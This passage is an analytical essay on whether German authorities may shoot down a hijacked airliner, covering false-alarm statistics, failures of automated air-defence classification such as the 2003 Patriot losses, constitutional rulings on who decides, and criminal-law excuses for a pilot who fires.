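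Some such attacks fail. In autumn 2026 the co-pilot of a flydubai airliner bound for Israel attacked the captain with the cockpit's crash axe, which the prosecutor general of the United Arab Emirates called an attempted "terrorist attack" (Abouhassira, El Dahan and Cornwell, 2026, *Flydubai co-pilot attacked pilot with axe, attempted 'terrorist attack', UAE says*). The co-pilot allegedly tried to take control with 182 people on board before passengers and crew stepped in (Business Standard, 2026, *UAE says FlyDubai co-pilot attacked captain with cockpit's crash axe*). The captain recalls immediately reaching for the knob that opens the cockpit door and shouting for help (The Jerusalem Post, *Flydubai captain describes co-pilot attacked*). The Germanwings captain was locked out by a similar door, which airlines had strengthened after 2001 to stop hijackers. Nobody on the ground could have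 known at the start how either struggle would end.

### A worked example

Even good warning signs can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1 suspect flight in 10,000 is a real attack, and that some indicator, perhaps a hijack code, flags 99% of attacks and clears 99% of innocent flights. The table applies these rates to a million suspect flights.

| Stage | Attacks | Innocent flights | Chance that a remaining flight is an attack |
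|---|---|---|---|
| All suspect flights | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by one indicator | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Flagged by a second, independent indicator too | 98 | 100 | about 50% |

Attacks are so rare that the 1% of innocent flights a "99% accurate" indicator wrongly flags far outnumber the real attacks. When the indicator raises an alarm, there is still a 99% chance that the flight is innocent.

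Suppose 150 people are on board, 1,000 are in the building below, and the chance of an attack is *p*. If the air force fires, the 150 die. If it holds its fire and the attack is real, all 1,150 die, so waiting leads to 1,150 × *p* deaths on average. Firing saves lives on average only if *p* is above 150/1,150, or about 13%. The chance of an attack is far below that after one alarm and well above it after two independent alarms.

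"On average" here means across all 198 flights with two alarms. A state that shot them all down would save 98,000 people on the ground, but it would also destroy 100 airliners that were going to land normally, with a total of 15,000 people on board.

The second alarm adds that much evidence only if it is independent of the first. If one faulty radio system causes both, as it apparently did on the Corendon flight, the second indicator will repeat the first one's false alarms. If it repeats half of them, about 5,000 innocent flights still trigger both alarms, and the chance that a flight with both is an attack is only about 2%. In this example, if the second indicator repeats more than about 6.5% of the false alarms, firing no longer saves lives on average.

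Other facts raise the 13% threshold. If *r* is the chance that the people on board regain control and land safely, and the wreckage would kill *d* people on the ground, then firing saves lives on average only when

*p* > (150 + *d*) / (1,150 × (1 − *r*)).

| Assumption | Chance of attack needed |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 13% |
| 30% chance that those on board regain control and land | 19% |
| Wreckage kills 100 people | 22% |
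| Both of these | 31% |
| Starting case, but with 30 people in the building | 83% |

If the passengers can only bring the aircraft down in open country, as on United 93, they die but the people in the building live. A 30% chance of that outcome raises the threshold from 13% to about 18%. The last row of the table matters most, because a minister may know that an aircraft is a weapon but not whether it will hit a full stadium or an empty field.

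Nobody knows what share of silent airliners are attacks. German fighters go up for silent airliners once or twice a month. If that has been true since 2003, they have done it around 400 times without meeting an airliner that someone meant to crash as a weapon. Dividing three by the number of cases, a common statistical rule, gives a true rate that is probably below 1 in 130 and could be much lower. The rate also changes with circumstances. After the second tower was hit on 11 September, another silent airliner over the eastern United States was far more likely to be an attack than one the day before. But one of the aircraft that Cheney authorised fighters to attack that morning turned out to be a medical helicopter.

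Anyone who would permit a shootdown when it saves enough lives has to decide the case on these numbers. The dignity objection doesn't depend on them. The judges would have reached the same result if *p* were 100%, because they refused to weigh 150 deaths against 1,150. Anyone defending the 2005 clause therefore has to answer two separate arguments, one about dignity and one about what can be known.

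### What software can add

Air-defence software links successive radar echoes into a track, an estimate of one object's position, height, speed and direction, which it updates every few seconds. It compares the track with other available information, such as the transponder code, the filed flight plan and the routes airliners normally use. Military systems also send a coded electronic challenge, known as "identification friend or foe", to which a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically. The software then assigns the track a category, using rules that its designers wrote or that it learned from past flights. For example, it may classify a fast object diving steeply towards a radar as a missile built to attack radars.

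Software can do some of this better than people. It can monitor thousands of tracks continuously, and it may notice within seconds that an airliner has left its route. It could also account for the fact that a hijack code and a dead radio often share a cause, which a frightened official might forget. But it works from the same signals as people do. The Corendon transponder would have sent it the same false code, and radar cannot show why a pilot has started to descend.

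Such software is also hard to test. Designers can measure its false alarm rate on millions of ordinary flights, but they would need hundreds of attacks to check that it catches 99% of them, and only a handful have occurred. They can simulate more, but this measures how well the software recognises attacks they imagined. With an unmanned aircraft, one source of evidence is missing because, as García Servert points out, there is no pilot on board to exchange hand signals with the interceptor.

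### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best-documented failures of automated classification come from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the American Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not reply to the electronic challenge. The battery's crew believed they were the target and fired, killing both airmen.

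A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were much broader than the Iraqi threat warranted, because they covered many types available worldwide. It thought a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment had probably contributed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They followed their rules for self-defence, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

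The second loss came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers told the battery to ready its launchers as a precaution, but did not order it to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the software fired once the launchers were ready.

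The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews "were trained to trust the system's software". That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the Iraq war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the main fighting. The board pointed out that with so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. It also blamed the poor performance of the electronic identification system and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and it called for more operator oversight and control.

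More oversight helps only if the overseer has something to add. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, because they lose the skill and alertness they would need when it goes wrong. A crew that sees the label "missile" on a screen and has a minute to decide is in much the same position as a minister who hears the word "renegade" on the telephone.

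People can also ignore software that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Under the stress of a surface battle, crew members reported a descending Iranian fighter. Better use of the system's data might have saved the airliner, so the Patriot losses do not justify simply trusting machines less.

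Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that joint training was poor and that people on the ship had failed to challenge the decision forcefully. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to US Central Command. All six crew members survived.

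On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer airliner approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, came under fire during a Ukrainian drone attack and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles fired at drones had exploded close to the airliner. It is unclear from his account whether the missile crew mistook the airliner for a drone or never noticed it.

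These shots were fired in wartime. In peacetime, an airliner over Germany is much easier to identify because it has a flight plan, a known operator and usually a crew who will eventually answer. But in a renegade case, it is harder to establish the intent of the person flying than to identify the aircraft. The controllers following Germanwings 9525 knew its type, route and airline but not what the man flying it intended, and more accurate tracking would not have revealed that.

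## Who may give the order, and whether that power can be passed on

Even with complete information about an aircraft, an official needs the legal power to act. In Germany, when the danger extends beyond a single Land, the constitution gives the decision to the whole cabinet. The cabinet may not delegate it, even to the defence minister, who commands the armed forces in peacetime. This rule comes from the less famous half of the 2006 ruling, which dealt with when the army may act inside Germany.

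### Soldiers as police helpers

Under Article 87a(2) of the Basic Law, the armed forces may act for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. Parliament adopted this rule in June 1968 as part of a package of emergency provisions. It wanted to stop governments from deriving unwritten powers for the army "from the nature of things". Three of the permitted exceptions matter here:

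- **Article 35(2):** after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident, a Land may ask for soldiers to help its police.
- **Article 35(3):** if the danger threatens more than one Land, the federal government may send soldiers without being asked.
- **Article 87a(4):** soldiers may help the police fight organised insurgents who carry military weapons and threaten the state or its democratic order.

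The Aviation Security Act relied on the two disaster provisions. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 February 2006* (2006), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that soldiers may act before the accident, here a deliberate crash, has happened. But it reasoned that soldiers who assist the police are doing police work, so they may use only the weapons that the Land's law gives its police, which excludes a fighter's guns and missiles.

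The judges found support in the history of the text. When parliament adopted it in 1968, it had in mind the 1962 flood in northern Germany and expected soldiers to cordon off property and direct traffic. The government's draft had said that soldiers would serve "as police forces". Parliament dropped the phrase, but the judges did not think it did so to allow heavier weapons.

### The full court allows military weapons

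Bavaria and Hesse had brought their own case against sections 13 to 15 of the Act. It went to the Second Senate, the court's other panel, whose judges disagreed with the First Senate on three points. The First Senate refused to change its position, so the Second Senate had to refer the dispute to the full court, the Plenary, where fifteen judges decided it on 3 July 2012.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that the disaster provisions do not rule out military weapons in principle. The word "support" does not specify what equipment soldiers may bring. Article 87a(4) uses the same word for soldiers helping the police, and lawyers accept that those soldiers may use military weapons against armed insurgents. The purpose of Article 35(3), which is to make the response to a danger effective, also favoured allowing such weapons. The majority found the records from 1967 and 1968 too contradictory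 to settle the matter. Parliament had been thinking of floods, but the majority thought this did not commit Parliament to an answer about aircraft used as weapons.

The judges then set strict conditions:

- The accident must be on a catastrophic scale. A danger does not qualify merely because the police cannot cope with it.
- It must already be under way. The harm itself need not have occurred, but it must be likely "in all probability" to occur soon unless someone intervenes.
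- Soldiers and their weapons must be the last resort.
- The government may not use the disaster provisions to get round the limits on fighting insurgents. A threatening crowd of demonstrators is not an accident.

A hijacked aircraft flying towards a city could meet these conditions, but an airliner that has lost radio contact does not. The judges said that Article 35 does not give the armed forces a general power to protect the airspace.

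The full court considered where the federal parliament gets its power to pass such a law, which weapons soldiers may use, and who decides. It did not reconsider the ruling on human dignity. Bavaria and Hesse had already dropped their challenge to the shootdown clause because the First Senate had voided it. So, as in 2006, no German statute may authorise shooting down an aircraft carrying people who take no part in the attack.

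Since 2012, parliament has needed only an ordinary statute, not a constitutional amendment, to let the air force fire at an aircraft carrying only attackers. It has passed one only for unmanned aircraft, in 2026, so the air force still has no statutory power to shoot down a piloted aircraft carrying only attackers.

### Gaier's dissent

Reinhard Gaier, who took part in the 2006 ruling, wrote the only dissent. He agreed with his colleagues about parliament's power to legislate and about the cabinet, but disagreed about the weapons. He regarded the separation of army and police as a lesson from German militarism and two world wars, and called it, in a journalist's phrase, part of the country's "genetic code".

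Gaier's historical argument is strong. The committee that wrote the final text in 1968 reported that it wanted to permit armed deployments "only if this is necessary" to fight insurgents armed with military weapons. Trade unions feared that governments would send soldiers against strikers, and Gaier thought that no broader power could have survived the public debate. The majority answered that the committee's sentence might refer only to uprisings and not to disasters, which is possible but isn't the natural reading.

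Gaier also accused his colleagues of amending the constitution themselves. After the 2006 ruling, a coalition of the two largest parties had tried to add a power to use military means in grave accidents, but lacked the votes. In his view, the court had now supplied that power. He thought the new conditions were too vague to restrain anyone. He asked what would stop a government from predicting catastrophic violence at a large protest, such as the one against the 2007 G8 summit in Heiligendamm, and sending armed soldiers.

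Gaier also argued from the cabinet's slowness. Floods and most other disasters leave at least some hours for a decision, while the cases that call for a fighter's weapons leave minutes. He reasoned that the drafters of Article 35(3) cannot have had such weapons in mind, since they gave the decision to a slow body. This proves less than he wanted, because Article 87a(4), which covers uprisings, also leaves the decision to the whole cabinet and yet allows military weapons. An uprising usually gives ministers more time than an aircraft does, so the argument mainly shows that nobody in 1968 was thinking about aircraft, which the majority had admitted.

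Gaier doubted that the public would gain much in return. Fighter crews could now lawfully fire warning shots near a hijacked airliner, but he thought the shots were unlikely to work when the law forbids the crews to shoot it down.

### A decision for the whole cabinet

All fifteen judges agreed on who decides. Article 35(3) gives the power to "the Federal Government", which under Article 62 means the chancellor and the ministers together. The 2005 Act initially followed this rule but then departed from it by letting the defence minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, if the cabinet could not do so in time. The cabinet's decision would follow later. The drafters expected that the defence minister would normally have to decide.

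The First Senate had already objected to this exception in 2006. Its judges thought that a decision by the whole government also protected the Länder better, because Article 35(3) lets the army take on a task that is a Land's responsibility without the Land asking for help. The full court agreed, then rejected each way of avoiding the rule.

The cabinet may not delegate the decision to one of its members. An office-holder cannot give away a power that the constitution has assigned to the office, although people can usually waive their own rights. Parliament may not reassign the power either, even for emergencies. Where the constitution allows someone else to decide in urgent cases, it does so explicitly. Under Article 13, for example, officials other than a judge may order the search of a home if delay would be dangerous, but Article 35(3) has no such clause for the cabinet's decision.

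The defence minister also could not rely on the general command of the armed forces, because Article 35(3) is the more specific rule. Some lawyers had looked for an exception in the state's duty to protect life or in unwritten emergency powers, but the judges rejected both arguments. They held that nobody can use unwritten emergency powers against a text this clear, though they did not rule out such powers altogether.

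The Second Senate applied these answers on 20 March 2013. It voided the defence minister's power to decide in urgent cases and upheld the other provisions under review, including those on forced landings and warning shots (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013).

They also explained when fighters need a deployment decision. A crew that checks on a silent airliner, or helps a pilot who is ill or lost, gives only technical assistance and needs no cabinet vote. Once the authorities have determined that someone intends to use the aircraft as a weapon, the fighters beside it become a means of intimidation and may continue only after the competent body has ordered a deployment. A jet that needed no cabinet approval one minute can therefore need it the next, without changing position. One awkward consequence is that officials who are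 slow to decide what the pilot intends can keep their fighters beside the aircraft for longer without a vote.

### Seven minutes from Frankfurt

If a hijacked airliner over Würzburg, in Bavaria, turned towards Frankfurt, in Hesse, it would have a little under 100 km to fly. At 800 km/h that would take about seven minutes, and the aircraft would cross the Land border on the way. This example assumes that only attackers are on board and that parliament has passed a statute allowing the air force to shoot such an aircraft down. If either assumption were false, even a unanimous cabinet could not lawfully order the shot.

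The ministers do not have to meet in person. In a 1994 decision on cabinet procedure, which the judges cited, the court required that every member learn of the pending decision and have a chance to take part, that enough members take part for the result to count as the cabinet's, and that a majority of those taking part agree. Friedrich Merz's cabinet had 18 members when he formed it in May 2025, so a conference call with about half of them might be enough if someone had tried to reach the rest.

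Even if officials needed only a minute to recognise the attack, another to alert the chancellor's office and three to get enough ministers on the line, just two minutes would remain, with the airliner about 27 km from the bank towers. In that time someone would have to describe the situation, the ministers would have to vote, and the order would have to reach a pilot already in position. The fighters would probably not have arrived yet.

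The cabinet probably could not vote in advance to shoot down an aircraft. The full court ruled out deploying the armed forces before a catastrophe is under way. A standing resolution to fire whenever certain conditions are met would also leave somebody else, or software, to decide whether they had been met. That looks very much like delegation, although the judges did not discuss such resolutions.

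A more promising method is to separate the deployment from the individual measures within it. The cabinet could approve a deployment once the authorities had evidence of an attack, while the suspect aircraft was still far away, and officers could then choose the measures. The 2013 order left intact the provision that lets the defence minister authorise the head of the air force to order warning shots. It is doubtful whether officers could also choose to shoot, since Gaier read the ruling to mean that only the cabinet may decide to use military weapons against an aircraft.

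One objection is that a rule nobody can follow in time forbids the action it is meant to regulate. Gaier himself wrote that, given the size of German airspace, a cabinet decision would hardly ever lead to timely action, so anyone who wanted an effective defence would have to amend the constitution.

The Federal Constitutional Court did not dispute the facts. In 2006 it had held that urgency could not justify letting a single minister decide. It found that the shortage of time showed that such measures generally do not fit the procedure in Article 35(3). In 2012 the judges added that the constitution's framers had deliberately kept the army's domestic powers narrow after a long and bitter debate, and that a court may not close a gap in protection by departing from the constitution's text.

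This is a convincing account of what judges may do, since parliament can change the rule if two-thirds of both chambers agree. It is harder to reconcile with the ruling on weapons, where the same judges relied on the need for an effective response. They could say that the text left room for interpretation on weapons but not on who decides. Even so, the two rulings together give the government a power it can hardly ever use against a fast aircraft.

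A slow procedure can lead to a premature decision, because officials have to start it earlier, when they know less. The First Senate noted this danger in 2006, observing that the Act's many steps would take considerable time and that Germany is a fairly small country to fly over.

### When only one Land is in danger

Article 35(2), on emergencies within a single Land, does not specify which federal body decides, so parliament is free to choose. In the 2005 Act it chose the defence minister. The federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed a change in December 2025 with its *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025). The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). On 6 March the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, decided not to call for mediation, according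 to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026).

| | Danger within one Land | Danger to more than one Land |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it in motion | The Land, by asking for help | The federal government |
| Who decided under the 2005 Act | The defence minister, in consultation with the interior minister | The cabinet, or the defence minister if time was short |
| Who decides under the current rules | The defence ministry, which must inform the interior ministry without delay | The whole cabinet |
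| Whether they may delegate | Yes, within the ministry | No |

The change from "minister" to "ministry" means that the minister no longer has to decide in person. The German government explained that consultation between two ministers took too long for defence against drones, and that the ministry would now decide along the military chain of command. The new paragraph does not limit how far down that chain the decision may go.

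Drones were the reason for the delegation rule, but its wording covers every deployment under the Act in a regional emergency. An officer with delegated authority could therefore send fighters to force a crewed aircraft off course or fire warning shots, provided the Land had asked for help. The officer could not order them to shoot the aircraft down, because no statute permits that.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the interior committee's report, records that the governing parties and the far-right AfD voted for the bill, and the Greens and the Left voted against it. The Greens complained that pointing partly to the armed forces and partly to the Länder left plenty of room to shift the blame if something went wrong. The Left cited an expert witness, Simon Gauseweg, who had stressed that military force inside the country must remain exceptional.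 According to the Left, he considered it conceivable only in a catastrophe that police methods are structurally unable to control. That is close to the full court's test, which limits when the ministry may act but doesn't determine who in the ministry decides.

The two procedures now differ so much that the classification of an emergency can determine whether anyone can act in time. The motor glider of 2003 took off in Hesse and circled over Frankfurt, so its case would probably count as regional, and a single officer could order the response. The airliner from Würzburg is faster and far more destructive, yet the cabinet has to decide on the response. A government short of time would be tempted to call that case regional too, arguing that only Frankfurt was in danger. The Bundestag's lawyers argued the opposite before the court in 2005, because an airliner at cruising speed inevitably crosses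 several Länder. The judges left the question to be settled case by case, so officials would have to answer it during the same seven minutes, while still guessing at the target.

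## Acting against the law and being excused for it

Suppose a German fighter pilot is flying beside a hijacked airliner that has 200 people on board and is heading for a stadium with 40,000 people in it. Nobody can lawfully order her to shoot. She fires anyway, and the airliner crashes in open country. At her trial for homicide, the judges have to decide whether the shot was lawful and, if it wasn't, whether to punish her.

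A justification would make the pilot's shot lawful, while an excuse would leave it unlawful but spare her the punishment. She would go unpunished either way, but the difference affects what other people may do. The German criminal code, available in English from the federal legal database juris, allows anyone to use necessary force against an unlawful attack on someone else. A second pilot could therefore lawfully shoot her down to defend the passengers if she had only an excuse, but not if she had a justification.

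Some lawyers think this result counts against the excuse. Hefendehl (2021), a criminal law professor in Freiburg, gives the usual answer in his lecture notes, *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle*. Lawyers refused to call the shot lawful precisely because they wanted the passengers to keep their right to be defended, so it is no surprise that somebody may defend them.

An excuse also covers only the person who has it. Under the code, anyone who induces or helps another person to commit an unlawful act is punished according to their own guilt. The minister who ordered the shot and the controller who guided the pilot to the airliner would therefore each need their own excuse. If the pilot's act were justified, however, there would be no unlawful act for them to have taken part in. Software cannot have an excuse, because only someone who can be guilty can have one.

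### Why necessity does not make the shot lawful

When a pilot fires a missile at a hijacked aircraft, criminal lawyers assess separately the destruction of the aircraft, the killing of the hijackers and the killing of the passengers. Destroying the aircraft is lawful under a civil code rule about things that are the source of a danger. Killing the hijackers is lawful as defence of others. Both rules protect the pilot from punishment, but they do not give the air force powers that the constitution withholds. Defence of others does not cover killing the passengers, because it permits harm only to the attacker.

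To justify killing the passengers, the pilot would have to rely on section 34, necessity as a justification. It applies to someone who averts a present danger that she cannot avert in any other way, if the interest she protects "substantially outweighs" the one she harms and her act is an adequate means. It clearly covers a passer-by who smashes a car window to free a baby from the heat. But most German criminal lawyers hold that nobody may weigh human lives against each other at all. On that view, 40,000 people in a stadium do not outweigh 200 passengers, and section 34 never allows sacrificing some lives to save others.

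Hefendehl describes the lawyers who disagree as a considerable minority, and their reasons differ. Volker Erb treats the passengers and the people on the ground as one group facing a single danger, of whom only those on the ground can still be saved. He argues that a law permitting the shot would not decide the passengers' fate, because the hijackers have already done that. It would only stop requiring that others die with them. This is a careful version of the "doomed anyway" argument, and it depends on the same uncertain prediction that the passengers will die whatever happens.

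Klaus Rogall and Walter Gropp start from the old obstetric problem of a doctor who can save a woman in labour only by killing the child being born. The child has done nothing wrong, but the danger comes from it, and the woman need not give up her life. They extend this reasoning to passengers on a hijacked aircraft, which is unconvincing because the danger does not come from the passengers.

Torsten Hartleb derives a duty of self-sacrifice from Article 20(4) of the Basic Law, the right of all Germans to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order. But that right belongs to citizens and is meant to limit the state's power, so it is an odd basis for allowing the state to kill them.

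The 2006 ruling creates a further difficulty for all of them. The Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament may not "classify such measures as lawful" by creating a statutory basis for them. Parliament also enacted section 34 of the criminal code. If that section permits a military pilot to shoot down an occupied airliner, it has the same effect as the clause that the judges voided. A defender could reply that the ruling concerned the state's powers and not an individual's criminal liability, which the judges expressly left open. But it would be strange for the same shot to violate the passengers' dignity in constitutional law and be lawful in criminal law.

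### An excuse for those close to home

Section 35, which covers necessity as an excuse, does not require interests to be weighed. Someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a danger to life, limb or liberty acts without guilt, even if she sacrifices several people to save one. Her act remains unlawful, but she is excused because a frightened person could hardly be expected to act differently.

Because that reasoning is narrow, the excuse covers only people who act to avert a danger from "themselves, a relative or close person". If the pilot's son was in the stadium, she could perhaps rely on section 35, but her wingman, who knew nobody there, could not, although he would be saving the same 40,000 people. Even the pilot might not be excused, because the section does not help people who must accept a danger because of a special legal relationship, and soldiers are a standard example.

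### The doctors and the transfer lists

German lawyers call the excuse that might cover both pilots *übergesetzlich*, or "supra-statutory", meaning only that no statute contains it. Courts and scholars developed it after 1945 in cases about doctors who had taken part in the Nazi programme of killing psychiatric patients.

Hefendehl teaches it through a doctor known as Dr P., who became head of several psychiatric institutions in 1941. The Reich interior ministry sent lists of patients for transfer, and he helped check them. Transferred patients went to Hadamar, in Hesse, where staff killed them with poison gas, and he knew what the transfers were for. The guidelines let doctors remove about 5% of the names, mainly people who could work, foreigners, disabled veterans and holders of medals. Dr P. removed 25 to 30%. He sent some patients home and placed others in church institutions. He saved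 30 to 40 young people by falsely describing them as educable, and had a group of 200 brought back from Hesse. The other patients on his lists went to their deaths, partly on his instructions.

The Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court, held in a decision published in 1953 that he had knowingly aided murder. He hoped to prevent as many deaths as he could, but he still intended to assist in the others. The number of people he saved did not justify his actions, and he would not qualify for section 35 because the patients were neither his relatives nor close to him.

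The excuse came mainly from commentators. Kristian Kühl, who wrote a leading textbook, concluded that doctors like Dr P. met all its conditions. It did not matter to Kühl that they had chosen who would die, because they could not have saved anyone without giving up the rest. In 1949 the supreme court for the British occupation zone had also been willing to spare such doctors, but it called this a personal exemption from punishment, not an excuse. In 2006 the constitutional judges cited two of that court's rulings when they left the criminal question open, as the full German text in HRR-Strafrecht's *1 BvR 357/05* shows.

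The pilot's situation resembles the doctor's in one important way, because everyone on the airliner will probably die unless somebody intervenes, as everyone on the lists would have. But the pilot does the killing herself, whereas the doctor helped others to kill. Hefendehl argues that the law has no need to punish the doctors because many people feel a moral duty to oppose a criminal regime with whatever means they have. That reason doesn't apply to an air force officer serving a democracy whose highest court has forbidden the shot. An excuse for her would have to rest on the pressure of the choice and her aim of saving lives.

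### Who would excuse the pilot

Most lawyers who do not accept that the shot is lawful would still consider excusing the pilot. They argue that she would also incur serious moral guilt by letting the attack run its course, and that punishing her would serve no purpose. In their standard treatise, Claus Roxin and Luís Greco would not extend this excuse to a railwayman who diverts a train from a damaged track and kills two workmen on another line, because the workmen, unlike the passengers of a renegade aircraft, were safe until he acted.

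The excuse also depends on how many people are saved. During the coronavirus pandemic, German lawyers discussed whether it would cover doctors who take a ventilator away from one patient to save another. Most said it would not, because it is meant for cases where a few are sacrificed to save many. Lawyers therefore count lives when deciding whether to excuse a killing, although they refuse to do so when deciding whether it was justified. They can defend this, because a court deciding how much to blame the pilot is not deciding whether the passengers had lost their rights. But it means that a pilot who shot down an airliner with 300 people on board to save 30 on the ground would probably go to prison.

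A pilot may also be mistaken about the facts on which the excuse depends. Commentators model the unwritten excuse on section 35, under which a person who mistakenly believes in circumstances that would excuse her is punished only if she could have avoided the mistake. If courts adopted this rule too, a pilot who shot down an airliner believing it had been hijacked, when it only had a broken radio, could go free if she could not have avoided the mistake.

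It is doubtful whether officials may use the excuse at all. It was made for people caught between two terrible choices, and that includes a pilot in uniform. But a minister has advisers, has had years to think about the problem, and acts for a state bound by the constitution. Tatjana Hörnle, who would let officials save the greater number, reserved the excuse for private people.

Burkhard Hirsch, who had brought the case against the 2005 clause, takes a stricter view in *Schäubles Quasi-Krieg* (2007). He treats the killing of an innocent person as always punishable, which rules out an excuse.

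In some countries the pilot could not plead necessity. Slovene criminal law had no such excuse, and Korošec (2006), in *Shooting down a hijacked civilian aircraft*, thought the shootdown a clear example of why it needed one. He also rejected the idea of a "law-free space", in which the law neither permits nor forbids the act. His objection is persuasive, because the passengers would have no legal protection just when somebody was about to kill them. Poland's constitutional court also referred to necessity when it struck down that country's shootdown clause.

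### A minister announces the order

Franz Josef Jung, a Christian Democrat, was defence minister when the constitutional court voided the clause. Eighteen days later he told a Berlin newspaper that he would order an aircraft shot down if the population were in immediate danger, citing supra-statutory necessity. In April 2006 he told another paper that he respected the judgment but that other rules applied in a state of defence. He recalled that, as a conscript in an air defence unit, he would not have checked whether uninvolved people were on board.

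These remarks had far less effect than an interview he gave the magazine *Focus* in September 2007. DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007) quotes him as saying, "If there were no other way, I would give the order." He wanted the constitution clarified, but the governing parties could not agree on how, so he said that in an emergency he would need "a method that goes above the law". That phrase looks like a literal translation of *übergesetzlich*, and it probably sounded less defiant in German. But Jung was misusing the term. A court can excuse someone after an unlawful act, but the excuse gives nobody the power to order one, and Hefendehl states plainly that it cannot serve as a legal basis for a shootdown.

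Dieter Wiefelspütz of the Social Democrats, who were in coalition with Jung's party, accused Jung of "openly counting on a breach of constitution". Hirsch said no minister in the Federal Republic had ever openly declared that he would disregard the court and order a crime. Jung's own party supported him. Its defence spokesman, Bernd Siebert, thought that, as the law stood, the decision was ultimately up to the minister.

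Organisations representing the people who would have to fire were less supportive. Bernhard Gertz, who led the main soldiers' organisation, warned that a pilot who obeyed an order to fire risked "finding himself in the dock", the news agency Trend reported. A spokesman for the air force pilots' union said its members had the right to disobey illegal orders, according to DW's *Pilots of the German air force are threatening to refuse* (2007).

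Jung had also told *Focus* that he and the air force leadership had decided before the 2006 football World Cup that only pilots willing to carry out such an order should fly. An officer at an air defence centre told a Leipzig newspaper that, because of these prior understandings, a refusal was "not conceivable". The Greens questioned the government about this, and its answers appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Haltung der Bundesregierung zum Abschuss bedrohlicher Flugzeuge* (2008). The government denied that Jung had ordered anyone to question pilots or that other superiors had done so. It said soldiers of one fighter wing had confirmed this to the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. The denial is hard to reconcile with Jung's account, because the air force could hardly put only willing pilots on alert without finding out who they were.

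### Whether a soldier may or must refuse

The Greens also asked whether soldiers would have to obey an order to shoot down a renegade aircraft, or would have a right or even a duty to refuse. The government's whole answer was that the defence minister gives only lawful orders. In reply to another question, it said that soldiers must obey lawful orders.

Under section 11 of the Soldiers Act, a soldier who disobeys an order that violates human dignity is not guilty of disobedience. Since the 2006 ruling, this rule has covered an order to shoot down an occupied airliner, so the pilot may refuse it.

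A soldier must refuse if carrying out the order would be a criminal offence. The judges left open whether it would be, but the cautious answer is that she must refuse. An excuse would only spare her punishment for a killing that the law still forbids, and she cannot know in advance that a court will grant it.

If she obeys anyway, the Act treats her as guilty only if she realises that she is committing an offence or if this is obvious from what she knows. The criminal code also excuses people who could not have avoided a mistake about the law. Neither rule would help her much after 2006, because nearly all German fighter pilots presumably know about the ruling. A minister's assurance that the order was lawful might help a little.

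A pilot may also refuse on grounds of conscience. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court sided with a major who had refused to work on software that he feared would support the Iraq war. Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007) reports that the defence ministry then gave its legal advisers internal guidance on such cases. The ministry wanted to respect freedom of conscience while affecting the forces' readiness as little as possible. Putting only willing pilots on alert would achieve both aims, but it would also keep the pilots most likely to object out of the cockpit.

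### "Terror" and its votes

The best-known case of a German pilot tried for a shootdown comes from *Terror*, a 2015 play by the writer and defence lawyer Ferdinand von Schirach. Major Lars Koch disobeys his orders and shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board as it heads for a football stadium with 70,000 spectators. The audience acts as the lay judges and votes on whether to convict him.

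In German theatres, just under 60% of the votes were for acquittal. The broadcaster ARD showed a film version on 17 October 2016 and let viewers vote. Of those who did, 87% chose acquittal and 13% a life sentence for murder. Neither audience was chosen to represent the public, so the gap between the two results is hard to interpret.

It is also unclear what the majority meant, because a "not guilty" vote could express two different views. Some voters may have thought that Koch was right to fire and that the law should say so. Others may have thought that he did something terrible and unlawful but should not go to prison for life. Lawyers call the first view a justification and the second an excuse, and only the first conflicts with the 2006 ruling.

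Thomas Fischer, a federal judge whose commentary on the criminal code the Constitutional Court cited in 2006, accused the broadcaster of "manipulation of the public". According to Hefendehl, he objected that the choice between acquittal and life imprisonment was a populist simplification of what a court can do. A real court could find the killing unlawful but excuse Koch, or convict him and reduce the sentence. The complaint is fair, and the broadcaster could have met much of it by adding one more option to the ballot. Without that option, the vote shows only that most participants did not want to imprison Koch, a view most German criminal lawyers share.

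### A ban that the state expects someone to break

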